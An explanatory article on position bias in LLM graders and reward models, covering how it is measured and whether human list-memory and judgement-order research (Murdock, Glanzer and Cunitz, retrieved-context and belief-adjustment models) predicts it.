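# What human list-memory research predicts about position biases in AI graders and reward models

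## What is position bias in an AI grader, and why compare it with human memory?

An AI grader has position bias if moving a candidate to a different place in the prompt, without changing its content, can change the verdict. The grader is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which is called the prompt. The candidates are usually answers written by other language models. If a grader picks answer X over answer Y when X comes first, and Y over X when Y comes first, the order has decided the verdict. Many researchers compare such effects to human memory, because people who study a list recall its first and last items best. How far the analogy holds depends on what graders do, how researchers measure the bias, and how language models process text.

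### Graders and what they read

Human raters are slow and expensive, and most open-ended questions have no reference answer that a simple program could use to check a reply. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether a language model could do the rating in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Such an LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to score, compare or rank replies.

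The prompt can take several forms. In pointwise grading, the judge reads a question, such as "Why is the sky blue?", and one answer, and replies with a mark, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers, labelled A and B, and replies with A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. In listwise grading, it reads a longer list, say four answers labelled A to D, and names the best or ranks them all. The number of possible pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since five answers make ten pairs and twenty make 190. Pointwise grading needs only one mark per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two good answers.

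Reward models are graders that developers train to provide a training signal for other models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe two designs. One is the scalar reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that one response beats another as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. If the model scores one answer 4.1 and another 2.3, d is 1.8 and the first has an 86% chance of being the better one. Training adjusts the model so that the marked responses score higher.

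A scalar reward model is trained on pairs of responses but scores each response separately, so the order of the candidates cannot affect its scores. A generative reward model writes out its verdict, often after comparing two responses in one prompt. It might write a paragraph on the merits of both answers that ends in "B is better". Pan and colleagues credit this design with verdicts that people can inspect and with better performance on unfamiliar data. But when two responses share a prompt, one has to come first, and that order can affect the verdict.

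Pointwise grading can also have position bias, because a scoring prompt often lists the possible marks with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a systematic bias towards marks at certain positions in that list. Shuffling the candidates would not remove this bias, because it comes from the order of the marks.

### Where the verdicts go

Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that developers use LLM judges to rank model outputs, train reward models and fill public leaderboards. Developers also use these judges to collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers is better, for training other models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point to hundreds of documented cases of companies using such judges to review the output of deployed systems.

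A bias towards one slot has different consequences in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N candidates and a grader keeps one. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with generated images, using a model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the judge. The judge chose from pools of four images, with every image shown once in every slot, and picked the first slot 52.5% of the time. Without position bias, it would have picked that slot 25% of the time. A user of such a system gets the first image far more often than its quality warrants. In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict becomes the reward that a model in training learns to maximize. Replacing human raters with a model saves money there, but Pan and colleagues list position bias among the drawbacks.

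A fixed response order can invalidate a leaderboard result. RewardBench tests graders on about 3,000 pairs of responses. Norman and colleagues found that the standard way of loading it for judges that write out their verdicts puts the better response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. They shuffled the order before testing.

### Measuring the bias

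The usual test shows the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. For example, a judge that must pick a winner might compare 100 pairs. In 70 pairs, it picks the same answer both times. In the other 30, its choice changes with the order, because it picks whichever answer is shown first in 25 pairs and whichever is shown second in 5.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the first slot | Wins for the second slot |
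|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First slot wins twice | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Second slot wins twice | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same candidate in both orders, here 70%. The remaining 30% are reversals, and some authors report this number instead, calling it the conflict rate or flip rate. The judge picks the first slot in 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%. These figures are invented, but Zheng and colleagues found results close to these when they gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers. It was consistent on 65% of pairs, chose the first slot both times on 30%, and chose the second slot both times on 5%.

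A judge can have an even first-slot share and still have low position consistency. Let f be the share of pairs in which the first slot wins twice and s the share in which the second slot does. Position consistency is 1 − f − s. Each consistent pair gives each slot one win, so the first-slot share is 1/2 + (f − s)/2, which depends only on the difference between f and s. If the 30 reversals in the example had split evenly, 15 each way, the first-slot share would have been exactly 50%, but the judge would still have contradicted itself on 30 pairs. If f and s were both one half, the judge would reverse every verdict when the order was swapped, and the first-slot share would still be 50%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, had a first-slot share within half a percentage point of even, yet it changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the order changed.

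Consistency also needs a baseline. A judge that chose at random would agree with itself on half of the pairs, so a score of 70% is only 20 points above chance. A score well below 50% indicates that the judge is choosing answers by their position.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a measure of direction in *Judging the Judges*. They called it preference fairness, and it runs from −1 (the first slot always wins) to 1 (the second always does). The formula multiplies the number of reversals towards each slot by that slot's share of all reversals, subtracts one product from the other and rescales the result. Without ties, this simplifies to s − f, which is −0.20 in the example. It therefore gives the same information as the first-slot share, and readers still need the consistency figure too.

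Some reversals come from chance rather than position, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different verdicts on the same prompt. To tell the two apart, researchers can repeat the identical prompt as well as the swapped one. Shi and colleagues define repetition stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. High stability rules out chance as the source of the reversals, but it doesn't show that the judge is fair. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B had the steadiest verdicts, with a reliability coefficient of 0.992 out of 1, yet it still changed 18.9% of them when the answers were swapped. Yagubyan reports that verdicts flipped in 13.6% of repeated trials on average, but those trials also shuffled the order of the answers, so the figure probably mixes chance with position.

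Labels also complicate the measurement of position bias, because the first answer is usually labelled "A". Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of label and position by renaming the assistants in their prompt. Anthropic's early model Claude-v1 had favoured the first slot on 75% of pairs. After the renaming, it favoured the first slot on only 11.2% and the second slot more often. Much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of graders that choose among answers to questions about videos, acknowledges that it could not separate the two effects, because the first slot was still labelled A whenever the options were reordered.

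### How a language model reads a prompt

Most current language models are decoders, which write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The same left-to-right rule applies when they read the prompt, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between the vectors. For each token, the model scores every token it can draw on and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. The token then receives a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Most models also use information about each token's position or the distance between tokens.

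The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a pairwise prompt contains the question, then answer A, then answer B, then a request for a verdict. The tokens of answer A can draw on the question but not on answer B, while the tokens of answer B can draw on both the question and answer A. The last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its verdict, can draw on everything. The same answer therefore produces different vectors in the first slot than in the second, so swapping two answers changes more than their labels. We can't tell from the mask alone which slot should benefit.

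*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the mask can greatly affect accuracy on a simple lookup task. The prompt listed 300 key-value pairs of random codes, followed by the key whose value the model had to report. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. When the key also appeared before the list, so that every later token could draw on it, the same model got every item right.

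### The analogy with human memory

Psychologists plot the probability that people recall an item against its place in the list, and call the result the serial position curve. In free recall, where people may report the items in any order, the curve is typically U-shaped because people recall the first items (the primacy effect) and the last items (the recency effect) better than those in the middle. A common explanation, which *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) repeats, is that people encode the early items more deeply and still have the latest ones in short-term memory.

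Liu and colleagues compared language models with human list memory after finding a similar U-shaped curve in the models' performance. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list. The models did best when it was at the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

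To extend the parallel to graders, we also have to assume that the candidates at the ends of the list are more available to the model when it reaches its verdict, and that greater availability makes a candidate look better. On a long list, this predicts that the middle candidates lose. With only two candidates, primacy favours the first and recency the second, so the curve alone does not predict which slot should win. In practice, Zheng and colleagues mostly found a lean towards the first slot, whereas *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when judging summaries, chose the second slot in 794 of the 795 cases where it picked the same slot in both orders.

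Shi and colleagues, among others, call a preference for the first answer "primacy" and a preference for the second "recency". In memory research, these terms describe better recall of items at the start and end of a list. The shared vocabulary makes the parallel look more secure than it is, because it is not yet known whether a grader's pattern of choices is related to the human pattern of recall.

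One reason for doubt is that the tasks differ. In a recall experiment, the list is gone by the time of the test, and the person has to reproduce it. A grader only has to choose among the candidates, and all of them are still in its context when it produces the verdict, so it may have forgotten nothing. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model on lists of 12 words and found that the model recognized the studied words perfectly at every position. If such a model favoured the first of two short answers, poor memory for the second would be an unlikely cause.

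A defender of the analogy can reply that a model may not use a text even when it is in context. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to use passages that were in its prompt, and Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve surprising because attention can technically reach any token. This reply is somewhat persuasive for long prompts, but much less so for prompts with two paragraphs, where much of the evidence on judges comes from.

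Order can also affect human judgement, so people and models can be compared on judgement directly rather than through recall. In people, the effect seems to depend on whether they revise their opinion as the evidence arrives or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths looked for the same dependence in language models. They found that many models diverged from the human pattern and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors.

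## What did the experiments on human list memory find?

The U-shaped curve is one of the most reliable results in memory research, but it varies with the task and the length of the list. Half a minute of distraction before the test can eliminate the recency effect, and most of the primacy effect disappears when people cannot rehearse. On lists of up to about four words, people recall every position about equally well. These conditions matter when comparing people with graders, which are often given only two or four candidates.

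### The two ends of the curve

The psychologist Bennet Murdock published the classic free-recall curves in 1962. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, the participants were 103 psychology students, whom Murdock divided into six groups. Three saw lists of 10, 15 or 20 common words at two seconds per word, and the other three saw lists of 20, 30 or 40 words at one second per word. This let him compare lists of different lengths that took the same total time. Every group showed both effects. The advantage for early words covered roughly the first four positions, and the larger advantage for late words covered roughly the last eight.

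In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz gave people lists of 15 words and asked them to recall the words either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Thirty seconds of counting removed the recency effect but left the primacy effect in place. By contrast, Cortis Mack, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *RECAPP-XPR*, note that list length, presentation speed and how common the words are in everyday language all affect recall of early and middle words but have little or no effect on the last few.

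Dewey Rundus studied the early words by asking participants to rehearse aloud during the list and taping them. *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, the Stanford report on this procedure, found that people rehearsed the early words more than the others, and that the more they rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They were also likely to recall whatever they were rehearsing just before the test. Rundus reported the same link between rehearsal and primacy in 1971.

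Rehearsal also changes which words count as recent. Someone who repeats the first word of a list while the tenth is on the screen has, in effect, just seen the first word again. *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) cites studies that plotted recall against the time of each word's last rehearsal instead of its place in the list. In those plots, the primacy effect disappeared and only the recency effect remained.

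### Two stores and rehearsal

Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin explained the curve in 1968 with two memory stores. Each new word enters a short-term store that holds only a few items, and once the store is full, each new word displaces an earlier one. Rehearsing a word while it is in this store builds a more lasting record in a long-term store. At the test, the person first reports what is still in the short-term store, which produces the recency effect, and then searches the long-term store.

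The primacy effect follows because early words share rehearsal time with fewer other words. Suppose that the short-term store holds four words, that words arrive once a second, and that the person divides each second equally among the words in the store. Once the store is full, each new word replaces one of the four at random. On average, the first word gets 2.8 seconds of rehearsal, the second 1.8 and the third 1.3, while each word in the middle of a long list gets 1.0.

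This account explains Glanzer and Cunitz's result well. Counting aloud fills the short-term store with numbers and displaces the last words, but the long-term records of the early words survive.

### Capacity and chunks

George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven chunks, give or take two. A chunk is a group of elements that a person already knows as a unit, so the number of letters someone can remember depends heavily on what they know. The string BBCNASAUSB has ten letters, but someone who recognizes BBC, NASA and USB has only three chunks to remember.

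In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit closer to four chunks. He argued that people reach seven by rehearsing and by grouping items into larger chunks, and that they retain only three to five when an experiment prevents both. Neither estimate translates directly into a number of candidate answers, because a single two-paragraph answer contains far more than four chunks.

A 1974 experiment also casts doubt on the idea that one small store explains both memory span and recency. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to hold six digits in mind while studying lists of 16 words. The digits should have taken up most of such a store and left little room for the last words, but the recency effect was as large as it was without the digits.

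### Short lists

Most free-recall experiments use lists of ten or more words, and the familiar curve comes from lists of that length. Ward, Tan and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, tested lists of every length from 1 to 15 words. In their first experiment, 55 participants each saw three lists of each length in an unpredictable order, at one word per second. After each list, they wrote down the words in any order.

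With four-word lists, recall averaged 81% and did not differ reliably between positions. With eight words, the primacy and recency effects were about equal in size. With 15 words, the recency effect was clearly larger, and people recalled only about 4.5 words in all.

People also began their recall in different places. Each row below covers 165 trials.

| Words in the list | Recall began with the first word | Recall began with the last word |
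|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9% |
| 4 | 70% | 11% |
| 6 | 36% | 25% |
| 8 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 14% | 32% |
| 15 | 11% | 33% |

The share of trials in which people began recall with the first word fell fastest as lists grew from four to six words, by about 17 percentage points for each added word. With 15-word lists, people began with one of the last four words in 72% of trials.

Even on lists of the same length, the recall curve varied with the word people recalled first. On six-word lists, people who began with the first word recalled the last word 53% of the time. Those who began with one of the last four words recalled the last word 88% of the time and the first word only 48%. An average over all trials mixes these two patterns, so a U-shaped average need not describe any single attempt.

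Hall, Jarrold and colleagues (2015), in *The Developmental Influence of Primary Memory Capacity on Working Memory*, used this change to estimate capacity in 101 children aged five to eight. They looked for the list length at which the curve stops being flat and the length at which people stop starting recall with the first word. In the adults Ward and colleagues tested, both changes happened at around five or six words, which is closer to Cowan's estimate than to Miller's. The comparison is only rough, though, because those adults were free to rehearse.

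The human task closest to pairwise grading is recalling a list of two words. People remember both words almost perfectly, so there is hardly any primacy or recency effect on recall accuracy. They do have a strong tendency to report the first word first, but reporting a word first is different from preferring it.

### Recency that survives distraction

Robert Bjork and William Whitten found a serious problem for the two-store theory by accident. Bjork (2001), in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory*, recounts that they wanted a procedure with no serial position effects. They showed people pairs of words, had them do arithmetic before and after each pair, and told them to rehearse only the current pair. After the last pair, people did more arithmetic, for longer than any short-term store should have been able to hold the words. Bjork and Whitten reported in 1974 that people still recalled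 the last pairs best.

Bjork and Whitten explained this with a ratio rule, in which the size of the recency effect depends on the time between items divided by the time from the last item to the test. Robert Crowder compared the items to telephone poles seen from a moving train. The farther away the poles are, the wider the gaps between them must be for them to look separate.

They tested the rule by giving people four lists and then asking for all the words at the end of the session. By then the gaps between words within each list were short relative to the delay, and the recency effect within lists had disappeared. The gaps between lists were longer, and people recalled more words from the later lists. That advantage had also disappeared on a surprise test the next day. Arthur Glenberg's group later varied the gap between items from 4 seconds to 7 days and the delay before the test from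 12 seconds to 14 days. The recency effect increased linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the gap to the delay.

In four experiments with 60 undergraduates, Glenberg and colleagues (1980) found that a harder distracting task between the pairs reduced the primacy effect but not the recency effect (*A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*). Not telling people about the coming test had the same result. Both changes discourage people from rehearsing the early pairs, so the results support rehearsal as the source of primacy. They also weaken the case for a short-term store as the only source of recency.

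Defenders of the two-store model could object that arithmetic may not clear the short-term store completely, since people might return to the words between sums. Cortis Mack and colleagues used a much longer timescale, sending eight words to people's phones, one an hour, and testing recall an hour after the last. They found primacy and recency effects in both of their experiments, which had 76 and 197 participants. No one thinks a short-term store holds a word for an hour without rehearsal, but the participants could have rehearsed during the day.

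Bjork and Whitten's long-term recency effect also disappeared when they tested recognition instead of recall. That suggests the effect arises when people search their memory for items they can't see, which a grader does not have to do.

### Retrieved context

Howard and Kahana proposed a single mechanism for recency at all timescales. They assume that a memory includes the mental context in which it was formed, a blend of the person's recent experiences and thoughts. This context changes gradually as new items arrive. At the test, the current context serves as a cue, and it works best for items studied in a similar context.

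They represent context as a vector of length one and update it with a drift equation:

tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β cᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after item i, tᵢ₋₁ is the context before it, and cᵢ is the context retrieved from past experience with the item. β sets how strongly a new item changes the context, and ρ keeps the context vector's length at one. For unrelated items, ρ is the square root of 1 − β².

For example, if the list is *boat, lamp, pear* and β = 0.6, then ρ = 0.8. Each word adds a separate component to the context, and the context before the list has a component called "start".

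| Context after | Start | Boat | Lamp | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| pear | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Memory links each word to the context in its own row. On an immediate test, the cue is the bottom row. We can calculate how strongly the cue activates a word by multiplying the matching numbers in the two rows and adding the products. For *boat*, this gives 0.80 × 0.51 + 0.60 × 0.38, or 0.64, compared with 0.80 for *lamp* and 1.00 for *pear*. The most recent word has the highest activation because its context has had the least time to change.

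In Howard and Kahana's model, the words then compete for recall, and each word's chance is proportional to e^(2a/τ), where a is its activation and τ sets how much small differences in activation matter. With τ = 0.25, close to the value that best fitted their data, *pear* has a 79% chance of being the first word recalled.

Distraction changes the context as well. Suppose that a period of arithmetic causes as much drift as six unrelated words. The table shows how likely each word is to be recalled first when the arithmetic comes only before the test, and when it also comes between the words.

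| Arithmetic | Boat | Lamp | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 16% | 79% |
| Before the test only | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Between the words and before the test | 10% | 14% | 75% |

Arithmetic before the test lowers all the activations, which shrinks the differences between them. Adding arithmetic between the words moves their contexts further apart and restores most of the advantage of *pear*. The equation therefore reproduces both Glanzer and Cunitz's result and Bjork and Whitten's. Howard and Kahana showed that, for all values of β and τ, the equation predicts a larger recency effect with arithmetic throughout than with arithmetic only at the end.

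The model also explains why people recall neighbouring words together. Across the lists in Ward and colleagues' experiment, people followed a recalled word with the next word on the list on about 50% of the occasions when that was possible, and with the previous word on 19%. They were less likely to jump to most words further away, but they went from the last word of the list to the first on about 21% of the occasions when they could.

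Suppose someone has just recalled *lamp*. In the model, this brings back the context in which *lamp* was studied, which overlaps with the contexts of *boat* and *pear* by 0.80 each. It also brings back the component that *lamp* itself added to the context. That component is part of the context of *pear*, with a weight of 0.48, but not of *boat*, which came earlier. If both parts count equally, the support before rescaling is 0.80 for *boat* and 1.28 for *pear*. The model therefore favours neighbours on both sides of the recalled word, but favours the next word more.

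The model has two weaknesses. Howard and Kahana acknowledge that it has no mechanism for primacy, which matters for short lists. In the example, the last of three words has a 79% chance of being recalled first, but Ward and colleagues found that people began three-word lists with the first word 88% of the time and with the last only 4% of the time. The equation alone also does not explain why recall is faster on an immediate test than after a delay, or why the tendency to move to neighbouring words starts out stronger on an immediate test and then fades. Some researchers therefore use a short-term store to explain immediate recency and drifting context to explain long-term recency.

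### The context maintenance and retrieval model

Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana extended this theory in 2009 with the context maintenance and retrieval model. It keeps the drift equation but also lets words cue others with related meanings, so recalling *fork* may bring *spoon* to mind. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* (Lohnas, 2024) describes a current version, which also includes a chance of giving up that grows with each attempt at recall.

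The model handles primacy by strengthening the links from context to the early words. The word in position i has a weight of

φᵢ = φₛ e^(−φ_d(i − 1)) + 1

where φₛ sets the size of the boost and φ_d sets how quickly it fades. If both are 1, the first three words have weights of 2.00, 1.37 and 1.14. Multiplying the activations from the example by these weights gives 1.28 for *boat*, 1.09 for *lamp* and 1.14 for *pear*, so the first word now leads. In a list of 15 words, the activation of the first word on an immediate test is only 0.04. Doubling it makes little difference, and the last word leads.

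In this simplified calculation, a single boost to the first items makes recall start at the beginning of short lists and at the end of long ones. But researchers choose the boost's size and rate of decay to fit the data. They usually justify the boost by saying that people encode the first items more efficiently, which the equation assumes but doesn't explain.

### Recall as an efficient strategy

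In *Optimal Policies for Free Recall* (2022), Qiong Zhang, Thomas Griffiths and Kenneth Norman used the representations and processes of the context maintenance and retrieval model to work out which order of recall would produce the most words. The best policy was to start at the beginning of the list and recall forwards.

The three-word example suggests why. Each recalled word is a better cue for the next word than for the previous one. Someone who starts at the beginning can use the stronger cue at every step, while someone who starts at the end has to work backwards using the weaker cues or jump elsewhere in the list.

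The better participants were more likely to start at the beginning and move forwards, which fits this result. Zhang and colleagues also compare the policy to the method of loci, in which people imagine the items along a familiar route and then retrace it from the start. The evidence from participants is a correlation, however, and people with good memories may find it easier to return to the start of a list. Most people do not follow the policy on long lists. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, participants began with the first word on only 11% of the 15-word trials. The theory is therefore better at explaining who recalls most than at explaining the usual recency effect.

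### Current disputes

Researchers still disagree about whether memory for order needs position codes, which link each item to a place in the list, such as "third". Many theories of serial recall, in which people have to report the items in their original order, assume that people use these places as cues. Retrieved-context theories don't include position codes.

The two kinds of theory make different predictions about what people recall after a mistake. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D and someone says A and then C. Theories with position codes predict that B will usually come next, because it is still available and early items are strong. In a retrieved-context theory, recalling C is a better cue for D than for B. For decades, researchers took people's tendency to go back to B as evidence against theories without position codes. But Gordon Logan and Gregory Cox showed that a retrieved-context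 model can produce this tendency if an error brings back the context from the start of the list.

Lohnas tried to explain both kinds of continuation with fewer special assumptions, using one model for free and serial recall. For serial recall, the model gives less weight to related meanings and to backward links. It also assumes a high probability of starting with the first item. Lohnas matched that probability to the experimental data, so the model doesn't independently explain where people begin. Lohnas notes that no model had yet accounted for all the findings on these errors.

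It is also unclear whether drifting context explains all the ways people recall lists. Li, Jensen and colleagues, in *A neural network model of free recall learns multiple memory strategies*, question this because the best strategy may depend on the task, and because memory experts use techniques such as the method of loci. They studied a neural network that could learn more than one strategy. In *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory* (2025), researchers also looked for optimal behaviour by training a network with an attention mechanism like those in language models. The network earned one point for each correct word and lost one for each wrong word and half a point for each repetition. If the best way to recall a list varies with the task and its rewards, the U-shaped curve may reflect the demands of free recall as much as any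 fixed property of memory.

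## Does what people remember from a list predict how they judge it?

What people remember from a list predicts their judgement of it best when they did not expect to judge it. People who do expect to judge it usually form an opinion as they read, and the order of the items can affect that opinion and their recall in different ways. This weakens the analogy with graders, whose task is to judge the candidates rather than recall them.

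### When recall and impressions differ

In 1963 Anderson and Hubert gave people lists of adjectives describing a person and compared their impressions of the person with their recall of the adjectives. The order of the adjectives affected the two differently, whereas the best-remembered adjectives should have counted most if people had built their impressions from what they remembered. Anderson concluded that people store an impression separately from the words it came from. *Affect and Memory* notes that several studies found the same difference, with early words counting most in the impression and late words recalled best.

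Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, tested this with 80 undergraduates, who read four pieces of information about each of several people. Some rated the person after every item, and others only after the fourth. Recall was much the same in both groups, with the first and last items remembered better than the middle ones. When people rated after every item, the latest item affected each rating most, but when they rated once at the end, the first items counted slightly more. How well people recalled an item had little to do with how much it counted in their impression of the person.

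Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, offered an explanation that distinguishes on-line judgements, which people make while the information arrives, from memory-based judgements, which they make later from what they can recall. In one of their experiments, people heard a five-minute conversation, rated how suitable one of the speakers was for a job, and then recalled what they could. Hastie and Park argued that recall should predict the rating when the request for a judgement comes as a surprise. If people expect the request, they can report the opinion they have already formed, so recall need not predict the rating.

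Many grading prompts state the task before the candidates. If language models worked like people, they would then tend to judge the candidates as they read them (on-line judgement), and the recall curve would predict their verdicts poorly.

### Evidence that memory still matters

Other psychologists have found a link between recall and judgement even when people expect to judge the list. In *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2009) asked students to rate the pleasantness of six-word lists from 0 to 100 and then recall the words. Most lists contained one unpleasant word among neutral ones. The table shows the averages for 35 students.

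| Place of the unpleasant word | Recall of that word | Pleasantness of the list |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 44.3 |
| Third or fourth | 56% | 49.7 |
| Sixth | 71% | 44.2 |
| No unpleasant word | – | 60.8 |

The unpleasant word lowered the rating most in the positions where people remembered it best. Hastie and Park had measured memory by the share of favourable points among everything a person recalled. When Aldrovandi and colleagues applied a similar measure to their own data, its correlation with the ratings was only −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. They found a link between memory and the ratings when they compared lists on which people recalled the unpleasant word with lists on which they did not. Some of the earlier evidence that memory and judgement are independent may therefore come from an insensitive measure. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, reached a similar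 conclusion from two experiments in which ordinary recall did not predict judgement but another measure of what people had in mind did.

Such a correlation could still arise without memory affecting judgement, because a word that catches someone's attention might both lower the rating and be easier to recall. *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, by Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues, describes an experiment that addressed this by changing people's memory after the list had ended. On half of the trials, participants spent ten seconds on a letter-typing task before rating the list. The delay reduced recall of an unpleasant last word by about half a standard deviation, and ratings of lists that ended with such a word rose by about the same amount. When the unpleasant word came at the start or in the middle, neither recall nor ratings changed reliably. The typing task could not have altered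 an opinion that people had finished forming during the list, so this is good evidence that memory contributed to the rating.

Aldrovandi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Montgomery and Unnava in which people read about a holiday and rated it. When they rated it immediately, they preferred holidays that improved over time to ones that got worse. After a delay, they preferred the ones that got worse, because the good start was now easier to remember than the bad end.

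These results do not show that people judge from memory alone. Aldrovandi and colleagues point out that people might form an impression during the list and then adjust it according to what comes to mind at the end. When they replaced the word lists with six-slide stories, a bad event at the end lowered ratings most and a bad event at the start had no special effect, and recall followed the same pattern. They suggest that people rehearse unrelated words but not stories, which would explain why the advantage of the first position disappeared. Answers given to a grader are connected prose, so in this respect they are more like the stories than the word lists.

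### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in its full form in 1992, explains how order can affect judgement even if people forget nothing. In this model, people start from their current opinion, called the anchor, and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, the rule is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ s(xₖ)

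Here Sₖ is the strength of belief, from 0 to 1, after the kth piece of evidence, and s(xₖ) is the force of that evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The weight wₖ depends on the current belief. It is αSₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in favour, where α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure a person's sensitivity to each kind. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the result as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and good news raises it less.

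Suppose an employer reads two references for a job applicant, one good (0.5) and one bad (−0.5). The employer starts with a belief of 0.50 that the applicant is suitable, and α and β are both 1.

| Order of the references | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Whichever reference comes last has more influence. The bad reference always halves the current belief, which lowers it by 0.375 when it is 0.75 but only by 0.25 when it is 0.50. In general, the gap between the two final beliefs is (α × the force of the bad reference) × (β × the force of the good one), here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and does not depend on the starting belief. If both references were good, the final belief would be 0.875 in either order, so the model predicts an order effect only for mixed evidence.

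The employer could instead read both references, combine them and adjust the initial belief once. If the references count equally, they cancel and the belief stays at 0.50 in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first items to count more when people judge a short series of simple items this way. For example, if the first reference has twice the weight of the second, the combined force is 0.17 when the good one comes first and −0.17 when the bad one does, giving final beliefs of 0.58 and 0.42. When the material is complex, the model predicts that people will update as they read, even if they have to answer only once, and the latest item will again count most.

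Tubbs, Messier and Knechel tested the model in four experiments on how auditors revise their beliefs (*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*). Order had no significant effect when the evidence was all positive or all negative. With mixed evidence, order mattered in both experiments when participants judged after each piece, but in only one of the two when they judged once at the end. These results fit the model well, but the content of the evidence can matter more than its order. In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, people read a story in two sections, and for two of the three characters, one episode shaped the final impression wherever it came.

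We can apply the model to pairwise grading by treating "the first answer is better" as the belief, the first answer's merits as evidence for it and the second answer's merits as evidence against it. If the two answers were equally good, a grader that updated its belief as it read would favour the second, while one that combined the evidence at the end would favour the first or neither. A preference for either position would therefore fit the model, and we can use it to make a firm prediction only if we know which way the grader works.

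### Contests, tastings and exams

Most of these experiments varied the order of information about one person or list, but a grader usually has to choose between competing candidates, so contests are a closer match. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries scored each song right after hearing it in some years and scored all the songs at the end in others. If memory caused the order effect, scores given at the end should have roughly followed the free-recall curve, and immediate scoring should have reduced the effect. But scores rose with position under both procedures, and also in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each performance immediately. Bruine de Bruin proposed that judges form their first impressions one at a time under either procedure.

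Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, measured this advantage at New Wave, a contest for young pop singers in which judges raise a scorecard after each song. From 576 results between 2005 and 2016, they estimated that the last singer would rank 18.6 points higher than the first on a 0-to-100 scale, or nearly three places in a field of 16. But position explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks, and the correlation between a later slot and a better rank was 0.19. At the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, the correlation was 0.14 for juries and 0.21 for viewers, though the statistical evidence was weaker because there were only 101 results.

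Both contests drew the running order by lot in those years, so stronger singers should not have come later on average. But Antipov and Pokryshevskaya acknowledge that later singers may perform better after watching their rivals. If so, some of their advantage would reflect better performances rather than bias.

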